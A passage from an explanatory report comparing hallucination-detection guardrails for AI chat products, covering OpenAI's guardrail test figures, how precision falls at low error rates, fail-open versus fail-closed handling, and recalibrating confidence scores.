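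OpenAI publishes the most test results of the group. With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, its guardrail had an AUROC of 0.876 on 300 statements about company filings. When it caught 80% of the hallucinations, about 81% of its flags were right. But half of the test statements were hallucinations. These figures imply that it also flagged about 19% of the correct statements, so if only 5% of a product's statements were wrong, just 18% of the flags would be right. The median check also took about seven seconds, which is too slow for many chat products.

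The products also differ in how they handle a failure of the check itself. If the checking model returns output that the software can't read, OpenAI's guardrail lets the answer through unflagged. If NeMo's checking model runs out of tokens before giving a verdict, the software blocks the answer. Letting the answer through suits a product where refusals do more harm than errors, and blocking it suits one where errors do more harm.

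The documentation for HaluGate, OpenAI's guardrail and NeMo doesn't give the true and false positive rates at the suggested thresholds. It also doesn't show that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of error, so an operator can't use these scores directly in Chow's rule. OpenAI's guardrail returns its confidence score with each verdict. An operator could log those scores for a few weeks without acting on them, have people label a sample of the answers, and use those labels to recalibrate the scores before choosing thresholds.
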